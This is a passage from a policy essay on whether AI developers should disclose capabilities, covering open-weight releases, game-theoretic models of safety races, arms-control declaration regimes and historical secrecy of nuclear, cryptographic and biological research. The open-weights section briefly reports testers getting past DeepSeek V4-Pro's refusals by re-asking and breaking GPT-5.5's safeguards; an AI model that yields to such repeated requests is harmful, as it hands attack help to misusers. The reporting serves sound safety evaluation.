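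The trial was easier in some ways than a real attack would be. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, a stock of materials and paid time, and they didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. The results therefore suggest that practical skill was still a serious barrier in mid-2025, but they don't measure how much of it remains for someone using a model from late 2026.

### The dispute over open weights

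Open weights let users run a model on their own machines without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their work, and study it in ways that require access to its parameters. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. UK AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models it compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices help attackers too, but a small hospital or a volunteer maintainer may have no other way to search their code for flaws.

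Users of an open model also don't need the developer's permission. Vetting favours organisations the developer has heard of, and safety filters refuse some honest requests. Governments can also interrupt access. eWeek reports that an American directive forced Anthropic to disable an earlier Fable model worldwide. A security team that had already downloaded an open model would have kept access to it.

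Critics of open weights reply that a developer can't recall downloaded copies, even if a new danger appears. The developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often undo that training. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, UK AISI's testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block attack development at all, according to The Decoder.

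Supporters of open models can argue that closed models aren't secure either, since UK AISI's experts broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. But OpenAI could then change the safeguards for every user, which nobody can do for downloaded copies of an open model.

Another defence of open weights is that one more release makes little difference when similar models are already public. This may be true of any single release, but the argument has the same weakness as the claim that another laboratory will soon publish anyway. If every developer relies on it, open models will keep advancing without anyone deciding that the next step is safe. Still, an American developer can't control what a Chinese one releases. If the American developer withholds its weights while Moonshot releases a comparable model, it deprives its users of the benefits and does little to hinder attackers.

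For hacking, the most sensible compromise is probably for developers to delay releasing the weights of a highly capable model until defenders have used closed models of similar ability for some months and patched the most important flaws. The lag between open and closed models already provides something like this by accident, but it shrank between 2025 and July 2026, and volunteers haven't been able to patch fast enough to take full advantage of it.

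Delay helps much less in biology, where there may be no patch to wait for. A developer can't easily release a model's skill at finding software flaws while withholding its knowledge of viruses, because both are in the same weights. UK AISI thinks a combination of methods, including changes to how developers train open models, could meaningfully reduce the risk, but that no current approach guarantees safety.

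## Whether knowing rivals' progress makes a technology race safer

An announcement about a new capability also reaches the developer's competitors, who may skip safety tests to catch up even if they have no wish to misuse the capability. Bohr thought that ignorance of rivals' progress drove countries to race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a mathematical model in which a race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself.

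### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that harms everyone.

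A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams' choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each team makes the best choice for itself given what the others choose.

Suppose there are two teams and both know that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. Its payoff from barely winning is therefore just under *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. The laggard has no reason to compete as long as

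*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

With an enmity of 0.8 and a small lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.25, so there is a 75% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.3, which would be worth almost 0.3 to the laggard, compared with 0.1 if it let the leader win. With a large lead of 0.6, the leader's safety level is 0.75 and the chance of disaster falls to 25%. A lead of 0.8 or more makes the race completely safe.

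To get the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues average over all the leads that chance might produce. Their formulas give these results for two teams:

| Enmity | Maximum capability (*μ*) | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows only its own capability | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

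A race is always at least as safe when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' progress as when they know more. A team that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would change the result, so it cuts fewer.

Whether a race is safer when teams know each other's capabilities depends on *μ*, the importance of skill relative to corner-cutting. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, so the danger comes from races in which both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, even between two strong teams. Both kinds of race become rarer as *μ* rises, but the chance that both teams are weak falls as 1/*μ*², while the chance that they are close falls only as 1/*μ*. Public information is therefore more dangerous than private information when *μ* is large.

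For two teams with an enmity (*e*) of up to about 0.62, the formulas imply that publicity increases the danger when *μ* is greater than ((1 + *e*)² + *e*²)/(3*e*). This threshold is about 1.67 for an enmity of 0.5 and 2.17 for an enmity of 0.25. It falls as enmity rises, and at an enmity of 1 publicity never helps. The claim in the paper's abstract that danger increases the more teams know about each other is therefore too strong. With an enmity of 0.5, publicity increases the danger only in races where the risk would otherwise have been below 27%.

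In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues could reasonably say that AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers now test their own models constantly and would know the results with or without a disclosure law, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns of the table.

### Adding luck

In this model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker team sometimes get lucky. If the two scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first team wins with probability

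exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂))

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A team whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 52% of the time if *m* is 1, and 73% of the time if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the result matches the earlier model.

Luck can reverse the effect of publicity. If two teams know they are level but the result is largely chance, neither gains much by dropping its precautions. Other teams can still learn from publicity that they are too far apart for racing to be worthwhile. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public information is safer than private information except in highly decisive races. In the example they plot, with an enmity of 0.9 and a *μ* of 1.44, private information becomes safer once decisiveness exceeds about 6.

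Emery-Xu and colleagues infer that publicity is useful early in a field's development, when nobody knows which ideas will work, and that secrecy is safer near the end. This is hard to apply to AI legislation because nobody can measure how decisive a race is. They suggest that people who expect rapid and certain progress probably believe that a race is decisive, and many AI developers now talk as if they expect such progress. But that belief could be wrong, and Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype could make a race more dangerous.

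### When rivals can respond

In both models, each team chooses its safety level once, so it can't react to what it later learns. Bohr wanted openness so that countries could keep an agreement, and a model with a single choice can't represent such an agreement.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1, and disaster becomes possible once the best model gets ahead of safety research. The firms might agree to advance no faster than *g*, but each would be tempted to cheat.

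Secrecy makes cheating more attractive. If a firm's progress stays hidden for a period *L* before deployment, it can race for that long without its rival noticing and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), where *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. For example, if safety research advances at half that top speed and new models stay internal for six months, a cheating firm could gain three months' worth of full-speed work before its rival responded.

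The effect of a shorter delay in learning about a rival's progress depends on how dangerous the technology is. If the danger is low enough, the firms won't hold back together even with a short delay. If it is high enough, mutual restraint can survive any delay, because neither firm wants to race even in secret. In between, restraint is possible only if the delay is shorter than some limit. But shortening the delay doesn't guarantee restraint, since both firms racing is an equilibrium at every delay.

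*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a related problem in which a firm that stops can't start again. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, they may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stops first can't expect its rival to respond promptly. But faster detection can backfire when firms trust each other only moderately, because each may wait for proof that the other has stopped when it might otherwise have stopped at once. If detection becomes fast enough, firms are no longer tempted to wait.

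Publishing methods could have a different effect from publishing measures of progress. In the model in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, laboratories that all published their findings immediately would slow down voluntarily, because none could get ahead by working faster. In an illustrative scenario, three racing laboratories pass through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. At the pace they would choose together, it takes 69 months and the chance is about 4%. Gan notes that real publication falls well short of this ideal because it comes late, leaves things out and reaches foreign rivals. Because the numbers are illustrative, the result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

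A laboratory that publishes only a test score keeps its lead, because rivals learn that they are behind but not how to catch up. Publishing the score therefore doesn't remove the reward for racing the way sharing methods would.

Limited experimental evidence suggests that people react to what they see rivals doing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed 338 people who played a repeated race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more but increased their own risk of a setback.

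In the experiment, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had chosen it, and they tended to choose it more often when they were behind. The effect of the opponent's last move was robust, but the effect of position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. These findings are exploratory, because the main preregistered hypotheses failed. Every player could see the opponent's moves, so the experiment can't show whether hiding them would have made the race safer. It does suggest that seeing a rival take precautions might encourage caution. People who worry about spurring competitors tend to overlook this possibility.

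Disclosing rivals' progress is most dangerous when they are close, small advantages reliably decide who wins, and nobody can agree to slow down. It is more useful when one side is clearly ahead, when luck matters a lot, or when rivals need to check whether the others are keeping an agreement. Enmity strengthens the case for secrecy in the original model, but it also makes agreements harder to trust without inspection.

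### The missile gap

The standard example of a race driven by ignorance began in August 1957, when the news agency TASS announced that the Soviet Union had successfully tested an intercontinental missile. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), traces to that year American officials' fear that they had fallen behind. Premier Nikita Khrushchev encouraged that fear by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

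American agencies disagreed widely about how many missiles the Soviet Union would have by mid-1961. According to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the previous year's forecasts were 50 from the Army and Navy, 150 from the CIA and 200 from the Air Force. That September, a new intelligence estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the number of launchers at 10 to 25. Emery-Xu and colleagues give a lower figure of four Soviet missiles, compared with 40 American ones.

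One argument is that the United States built missiles quickly because it wrongly thought it was behind, and that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly showing that this was wrong. This is plausible for the first few years. But the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, and it built over 95% of them after learning that it was ahead. Ignorance may have started the programme, but it continued for some other reason, perhaps the money and political support already behind it.

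The Soviet Union also had a strong reason to keep quiet, because honest disclosure would have shown its enemy how weak it was. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official announced publicly that American nuclear forces were far superior. Within a year the Soviet Union was secretly moving missiles to Cuba, and some historians think it did so partly to make up for its exposed weakness. In the models, a laggard that learns it is far behind mostly gives up, but a real one may look for a shortcut instead.

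Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the missile gap with a case in which publicity sped up a race. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme a low priority, but he reversed course after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States launched its own satellite four months after Sputnik. They also point to South Africa, which built nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to do the same. These examples fit the theory well, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, and other cases might fit it badly.

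Khrushchev's boast is the part of the story most relevant to AI. He made a false claim that nobody could check, and the Americans might have been better informed if he had stayed silent. A company with investors to impress has a similar motive to exaggerate. Requiring companies to publish measures of their progress could make this worse unless outsiders can test the claims.

### Declarations under three arms treaties

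Governments have since agreed to tell each other about dangerous research and materials in several treaties, with very different arrangements for checking.

| Regime | What countries declare | Who receives it | What outsiders can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Additional Protocol | Nuclear sites, equipment and research on the fuel cycle, even without nuclear material | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in confidence | Whether declarations fit with site visits, samples and other evidence |
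| Chemical Weapons Convention | Weapons, former weapons factories and industrial plants that handle listed chemicals | The treaty's inspectorate and member states, with protection for business secrets | Destruction of declared weapons and activity at declared plants |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Secure laboratories, defence research, unusual outbreaks and past weapons programmes | Other member states, and the public if the country agrees | Nothing, under the reporting system |

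The IAEA's experience in Iraq is the reason the Additional Protocol covers research. Before 1991 its inspectors checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, but Iraq also had a large secret weapons programme, some of it at a site they were already visiting. The protocol, which the agency adopted in 1997, requires a country to describe government-backed research on processes such as enriching uranium, including experiments that use no uranium. The government must also make every reasonable effort to find out about private research on enrichment and reprocessing, and report it. Basic and theoretical research is exempt.

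Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can compare countries' nuclear declarations with satellite images, scientific papers and trade records. They can also visit locations, often with 24 hours' notice, and take samples that reveal tiny traces of nuclear material. But under its Additional Protocol, the agency won't try to verify the declarations "mechanistically or systematically". If a country can't give access to a declared research laboratory, it may try to satisfy the agency by other means. The agency is therefore better at finding an enrichment plant than at proving that a few scientists haven't done calculations for a bomb.

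Rivals learn the agency's conclusions but not the full declarations, so a neighbouring country can be reassured without getting technical details it could copy. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a stronger version of this bargain, in which the leader shares other discoveries with a laggard that gives up the dangerous technology. Such a pact can sometimes enforce itself because the laggard loses the benefits if it cheats.

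Argentina and Brazil went further and disclosed their nuclear work directly to each other. Both had secretly learned to enrich uranium, and in the 1980s each told the other shortly before announcing it publicly. Their presidents visited each other's plants, and in 1991 the two countries created a joint agency through which inspectors from each country check the other's facilities. Both were also leaving military rule and improving their relations, so the openness may have partly resulted from reduced hostility. But they had been rivals of similar ability, the case in which public information looks dangerous under the original model.

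The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the strongest system for checking what countries declare. Its inspectors confirmed the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, finishing in 2023. They also visit chemical plants under rules that let companies protect trade secrets.

The main weakness of declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention is undeclared activity. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but the treaty's investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin in 2017. Any member can request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country, yet none is known to have done so in more than 25 years. Small-scale research is also largely invisible, because a laboratory making less than 100 grams a year of the most dangerous chemicals for medical or research purposes generally doesn't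 have to be declared.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection body. Since 1987 its members have exchanged annual reports called confidence-building measures, which cover matters such as their most secure laboratories and research on defence against biological attack. In a typical year in the late 2010s, about 80 of some 180 members sent one. The share passed half in the early 2020s. A small United Nations office collects the reports but doesn't check whether they are true.

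The Soviet Union took part in the early exchanges while running an enormous illegal weapons programme, which Russia's president acknowledged only in 1992. A false report may be worse than a missing one if it gives other countries unjustified confidence. Honest reports also have limited value, because readers can learn that a laboratory exists but not what its work is for, since research on defending against a pathogen can look very much like research on using it.

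### What rivals would learn from AI progress measures

How much published progress measures would spur competitors depends partly on what those competitors already know. They can buy access to a released model and test it, and companies already advertise impressive results. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy and so make public debate harder. The public may therefore lose more information than well-connected rivals do. Under a legal duty to disclose, both rivals and the public would learn the most about unreleased models.

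If one company announces that its unreleased model can do most of its engineers' work, a company close behind might well shorten its safety tests. The announcement might also correct a rumour that the leader was a year ahead, and reassure the company behind. We can't tell from the models which is more likely without knowing how close the companies are and how much they think a small lead is worth.

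The case for sharing is much stronger once developers promise to slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for developers to pace their work so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies voiced support. A company that can't see its rivals' internal progress has little reason to believe such promises. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could close the gap between internal progress and what others can observe. The White House Accord's auditors wouldn't currently do this because, as Gan points out, the accord sets no limit on speed.

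Instead of publishing every score, the evaluators could follow the IAEA's practice of collecting detailed evidence and releasing a conclusion, such as whether each company had kept to the agreed pace. That would expose cheating without telling a lagging company exactly how far behind it was. The confidential summaries that American developers send to the states can't reassure rivals, because rivals never see them.

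Some measures would be much easier to verify than others. An evaluator can rerun a test on the same model, and inspectors can count chips in a data centre, the method the draft treaty on AI research mainly relies on. Outsiders can't easily repeat the judgments behind a company's estimate of how much AI has sped up its own research. An important new algorithm may be as hard to find as a few grams of a chemical in an undeclared laboratory. A law should therefore favour standard tests over companies' own accounts of their progress, even if those accounts would be more interesting.

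Common reporting dates would also help. If every large developer published on the same day each quarter, none could read a rival's results before deciding what to say about its own. Foreign developers outside the law's reach could still read the reports without publishing their own.

Delaying publication would make the information less useful to rivals, but it would also delay warnings to hospitals and software maintainers. A legislature could combine the prompt notice that Ball and Kokotajlo proposed with a delay of several months before the developer publishes scores that show how far ahead it is. Rivals would still learn that someone had the capability, but that is probably acceptable if the danger is serious enough to justify warning the public.

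## Whether governments can keep civilian research secret

Proposals to delay scores, redact methods or classify algorithms depend on keeping the information secret. Governments have long experience of this with their own military projects, but frontier AI research is harder to keep secret because it comes mostly from civilians, who change employers, talk to colleagues and can move abroad. Physicists, inventors, cryptographers and biologists have come under pressure to withhold civilian research, and some of their secrets lasted for decades while others lasted a few weeks.

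### Szilard's two attempts

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had recently fled to England from the Nazis, realised that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. If a neutron hit an atom and made it release two neutrons, those could hit two more atoms, and so on. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he also suggested that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists weren't interested. They thought his reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the version he then had in mind, and they suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

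Szilard was in New York when he heard about the discovery of uranium fission in January 1939. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down the possibility of a chain reaction and Szilard by assuming that one would happen.

Szilard then wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls that he wanted physicists in England, France and America to discuss the matter privately, and to publish nothing if fission turned out to release neutrons. But he told Joliot to expect a telegram if the Americans agreed on anything, and for weeks he didn't send one. The French assumed he had given up, and in March they published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

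That same week German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and the Columbia group agreed to delay its own papers. Szilard and his friends quickly won the support of a laboratory in Washington, the editor of the main American physics journal and two prominent British physicists. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but went along with the plan. Under it, scientists would still send their papers to journals, which would hold them unprinted, so that nobody lost credit for being first.

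The French refused in early April. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and his group doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. They also needed to publish first to get money for research on nuclear power. A press report had wrongly suggested that an American laboratory had already announced their discovery, so they thought the secret was out. Columbia then released its papers, ending Szilard's first attempt at secrecy after about a month. On 22 April the French published an estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Germany wrote to their government about it.

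Szilard's second attempt worked better. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a manuscript (Szilard, 1940) and asked the editor not to print it until Szilard telegraphed. He then pressed other people to do the same. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold his measurement of carbon, but gave way when a senior colleague took Szilard's side. German scientists later got the same measurement wrong. Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor could produce a new fissionable element. That element, plutonium, turned out to be the easiest route to a bomb.

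One important paper was still published in June because its authors hadn't realised that their work on new elements was related to fission. By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was organising a committee to review papers before journals printed them. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's 1945 account of the bomb project, editors sent Breit papers they were unsure about publishing. He usually circulated them to a small group of scientists and then told the editors whether to publish. The arrangement was entirely voluntary and still nominally in effect in June 1945.

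Several things had changed since the first attempt. France was falling to Germany, so scientists who had opposed secrecy a few months earlier now accepted it. Breit, a member of the National Academy of Sciences, could write to editors with its authority. Nearly all important American physics papers also passed through one editor's office, which made them easy to stop. Most physicists soon joined war work, so there were few papers left to review.

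The secrecy had drawbacks even for the countries it was meant to protect. British and French scientists didn't know about Fermi's carbon result either, and considered carbon an unlikely choice for a reactor. Scientists whose papers the committee held back went years without credit for them. Szilard saw that this would most hurt young physicists who weren't yet well known, and he suggested paying them extra.

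### Born secret

After the war Congress replaced this voluntary system with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Information is normally open until officials decide to classify it, but under this act and the 1954 act that replaced it, information about the design of nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that a person who passes it on commits a crime if they intend to harm the United States or have reason to believe that somebody will use it to do so. The government can also ask a court to stop them in advance.

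In 1979, the US government went to court to stop the *Progressive* from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had worked this out from public sources and interviews with scientists and government employees. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined concepts that nobody had published together before. The judge, with some apprehension, ordered the magazine not to publish.

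The order lasted about six months. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from another amateur containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court ruled on whether the born secret rule was constitutional. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of the historian Alex Wellerstein's book on nuclear secrecy, raises the question of whether the government leaked the secret itself by trying to suppress the article. Many people had guessed at how the bomb worked, and officials showed which guess to take seriously by going to court.

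American scientists came up with the design for the hydrogen bomb in 1951, and it stayed out of print until an article described it in 1979. Secrecy did much less to hold back other governments. The Soviet Union tested a bomb of this kind in 1955, and Britain, China and France had hydrogen bombs by the end of 1968. No private group has built one since the article came out, which suggests that the difficulty of getting plutonium or enriched uranium has done more to limit the spread of these weapons than secrecy about the design. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 also cut off Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the first atomic bombs, but Britain had built its own by 1952.

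### Secret patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also lets the government keep an invention secret when somebody applies for a patent. An ordinary patent requires the inventor to publish enough detail for a skilled person to make the invention. According to a Federal Register (2025) notice, the patent office must issue a secrecy order if the head of an interested agency decides that publication would harm national security. The inventor then can't get the patent or tell anyone about the invention. *Dangerous Minds* (Vanzant, 2010) gives the maximum penalty for disobeying as two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

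At the end of September 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*, an anonymous web page, puts the 2025 total at 6,543. The page is a weak source, but its total is consistent with the official 2024 figure, since adding the 102 new orders it counts and subtracting the 30 withdrawn ones gives exactly 6,543.

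Agencies must renew each secrecy order every year in peacetime, but they rarely end one. Over the five years to September 2024, they imposed 674 new orders and rescinded 81. They imposed 356 of the new orders in the final year, up from 125 the year before. Only 76 of the 674 applied to private inventors, and none of those came in the final year. Most apply to government employees and contractors, who have an obvious reason to cooperate.

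Private inventors get little warning that the government may object to their work. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) reports that the list of sensitive technologies is classified. The most recent readable version dates from 1971 and includes solar generators and inflatable boats as well as chemical weapons. Inventors can appeal, but may not know why the government objected. The law promises compensation, but a 1980 congressional report called this right "more illusory than real".

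The best evidence on the harm such secrecy does comes from the Second World War, when the patent office issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders and lifted nearly all of them once the war ended. The economist Daniel Gross compared the secret inventions with similar ones that weren't kept secret, and tracked the affected companies' later patents. The orders seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, but the companies shifted their patenting away from the affected fields, and this lasted until at least 1960. Secrecy also made the inventions harder to sell and harder for others to build on. The comparison is imperfect because officials picked the inventions with the most military value, and some of those might have had fewer civilian uses anyway.

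The system has a large gap because the government can only suppress an invention that somebody submits. Patent law lets inventors apply up to a year after they publish, so the idea may already be in a journal by the time officials see the application. Nestor argues that changes in 2013 weakened the act by widening the exceptions for earlier publication. An inventor who keeps a method as a trade secret may never apply, and AI companies protect much of what they know about training models this way.

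### Codes and export controls

For most of the twentieth century, governments did nearly all the serious research on codes. That changed in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people to communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. In 1977 an NSA employee wrote to an engineers' society to warn that discussing such work at an international conference could break the law on arms exports. In 1978 the government put secrecy orders on two civilian encryption devices, one by a university professor, and lifted both within months after protests.

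The NSA then tried persuasion. In 1981 a group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers before publishing them. Vanzant considers this long-standing arrangement an encouraging example of self-regulation. But researchers who disagreed with the agency could publish anyway, and the most important ideas were already in print. In 2004 a National Academy of Sciences committee rejected the same system for biology because biologists publish far too many papers to review this way.

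In 1974 researchers at IBM discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attacking ciphers that the NSA seems to have known about already. IBM agreed to keep it quiet, and academics didn't publish it until about 1990. GCHQ, the British code-breaking agency, was less successful at keeping the idea behind Diffie and Hellman's system secret. One of its employees thought of it in 1970 and the agency told nobody outside, but Diffie and Hellman published it in 1976 without knowing about the British work. GCHQ kept its documents secret until it admitted the discovery in 1997, when the idea had been public for 21 years.

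For decades the American government also treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. By the early 1990s companies could generally get permission to sell abroad only if they weakened their products, often to keys of 40 bits. Such a key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, few enough that in 1995 a French student found a key in eight days using computers at his research institute and two universities. The rules were also easy to evade. Supporters of an encryption program called PGP published its code as a book, which they could export freely, and people in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

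Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court because he wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. A trial court agreed in 1996 that code could be speech and that the licensing system was a prior restraint. In 1999 an appeals panel upheld the ruling for source code, which programmers read and write, but not for the version that only machines read. The appeals court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Mark and Scher stress that *Bernstein* is therefore not a binding precedent. They also think it applies only to software used directly in academic research.

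By 2000 the government had dropped most controls on ordinary commercial and open-source encryption, but some of the damage lasted much longer. Developers left the weak export settings in their software so that it would work with older products. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers into using those settings, which left Americans vulnerable too. This case seems to support Kantrowitz's complaint that secrecy about codes would weaken the country's own defences.

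### Biology before and after publication

Biologists had meanwhile tried restricting experiments instead of publications. In 1974 a group of American scientists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results would be dangerous. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The American government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as the experiments proved safer than feared.

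Asilomar is probably the most popular precedent for a voluntary pause, but it provides little evidence about secrecy, because the scientists debated the dangers in front of reporters and withheld nothing they had learned. The pause was also short and affected fairly few laboratories, many of which depended on government grants.

US rules on publishing research come largely from a Cold War dispute. In the early 1980s, some officials wanted to stop the Soviet Union from learning from American universities. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 1982 that the country would gain more from "security by accomplishment" than from secrecy. It accepted limited restrictions in a few grey areas, such as university research that led directly to a military process. In 1985 President Reagan signed a directive that leaves federally funded fundamental research unrestricted unless the government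 classifies it or a statute says otherwise. A later National Academies report takes much the same view. Research Professional News summarises its advice as protecting the country's capacity to innovate rather than its innovations.

*Options for Management of Potentially Dangerous Information Generated by Life Sciences Research* (Imperiale and Relman, 2017) argues that this leaves officials with a choice between publishing a result to everyone and classifying it. Classification suits biology poorly because most of the agencies that fund biological research don't support secret work, and a project may involve students and collaborators from several countries who could never get security clearances.

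The bird flu dispute showed how awkward this choice can be. In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made the H5N1 virus contagious between mammals. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2019), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, report that the virus had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections, though it did not spread easily between people. A second group, led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka, had reached a similar result by a different method. The American government had paid for the work, and its biosecurity advisers recommended against publishing the papers in full.

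Officials couldn't find a workable legal way to publish only the conclusions and send the details to the scientists and health officials who needed them. The Dutch government tried to treat Fouchier's paper as a controlled export. In spring 2012 the advisers looked at revised versions and changed their minds, and both papers came out within a few months. The delay gave experts time to consider the danger, but because of the publicity, everyone also knew which papers to look for.

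Too much caution can also make it harder to work out how big a danger is, as Lewis and colleagues show with a case from 2013. Researchers in California reported what they thought was a new type of botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin could stop. They published the discovery without the toxin's genetic sequence, so other laboratories couldn't easily develop a treatment. When some of those laboratories eventually got samples, they found that an existing antitoxin could stop it.

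Since then American policy has focused on reviewing experiments before anyone does them. This is sensible, because a result is much harder to contain once a whole laboratory knows it. Imperiale and Relman give the example of trying to create an airborne form of HIV. They see no benefit in doing the experiment, so nobody should have to decide whether to publish the results.

It is harder to write a rule that picks out the right experiments. A 2014 American policy applied to seven kinds of experiment on a short list of dangerous organisms and toxins. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to control mice had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed vaccinated animals, which raised fears that somebody could do the same with smallpox. Mousepox wasn't on the list, so a similar experiment could have escaped review.

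From 2014 to 2017, the government also stopped funding some experiments that might make viruses more dangerous. It then introduced a special review for them. In May 2024 it announced a broader policy to replace these rules, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that halted federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind until a new policy was ready, and ended it in countries such as China and Iran. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal grants for up to five years. The White House science office had 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy but missed the deadline. In the order, Trump also asked for a plan to cover research without federal funding, which the earlier rules had mostly not covered.

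### When secrecy lasted

The table compares five of these secrets by how long it took for outsiders to get the information.

| Secret | Who kept it | How long it lasted | How outsiders got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon's suitability for reactors | American physicists, then the government | About 5 years | The government described the bomb project after the war |
| The hydrogen bomb's mechanism | The American government | About 4 years from the Soviet Union, 28 from the public | Soviet scientists worked it out; later, so did amateurs |
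| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM and the NSA | About 16 years | Academics rediscovered it |
| The idea of public-key encryption | GCHQ | About 6 years | Academics rediscovered it |
| How to make H5N1 spread between mammals | Two laboratories and two journals | Under a year | The government's advisers changed their minds |

The need for scarce materials did the most to limit what people could do with a secret after it got out. It matters less in cryptography, where anyone with a computer can use a new idea, and biology is somewhere in between. Secrecy also worked better when few people could make the discovery for themselves. This probably explains why differential cryptanalysis stayed hidden for so long, since hardly anyone outside government designed ciphers professionally in 1974. But GCHQ's experience shows that even a few outsiders can rediscover a secret.

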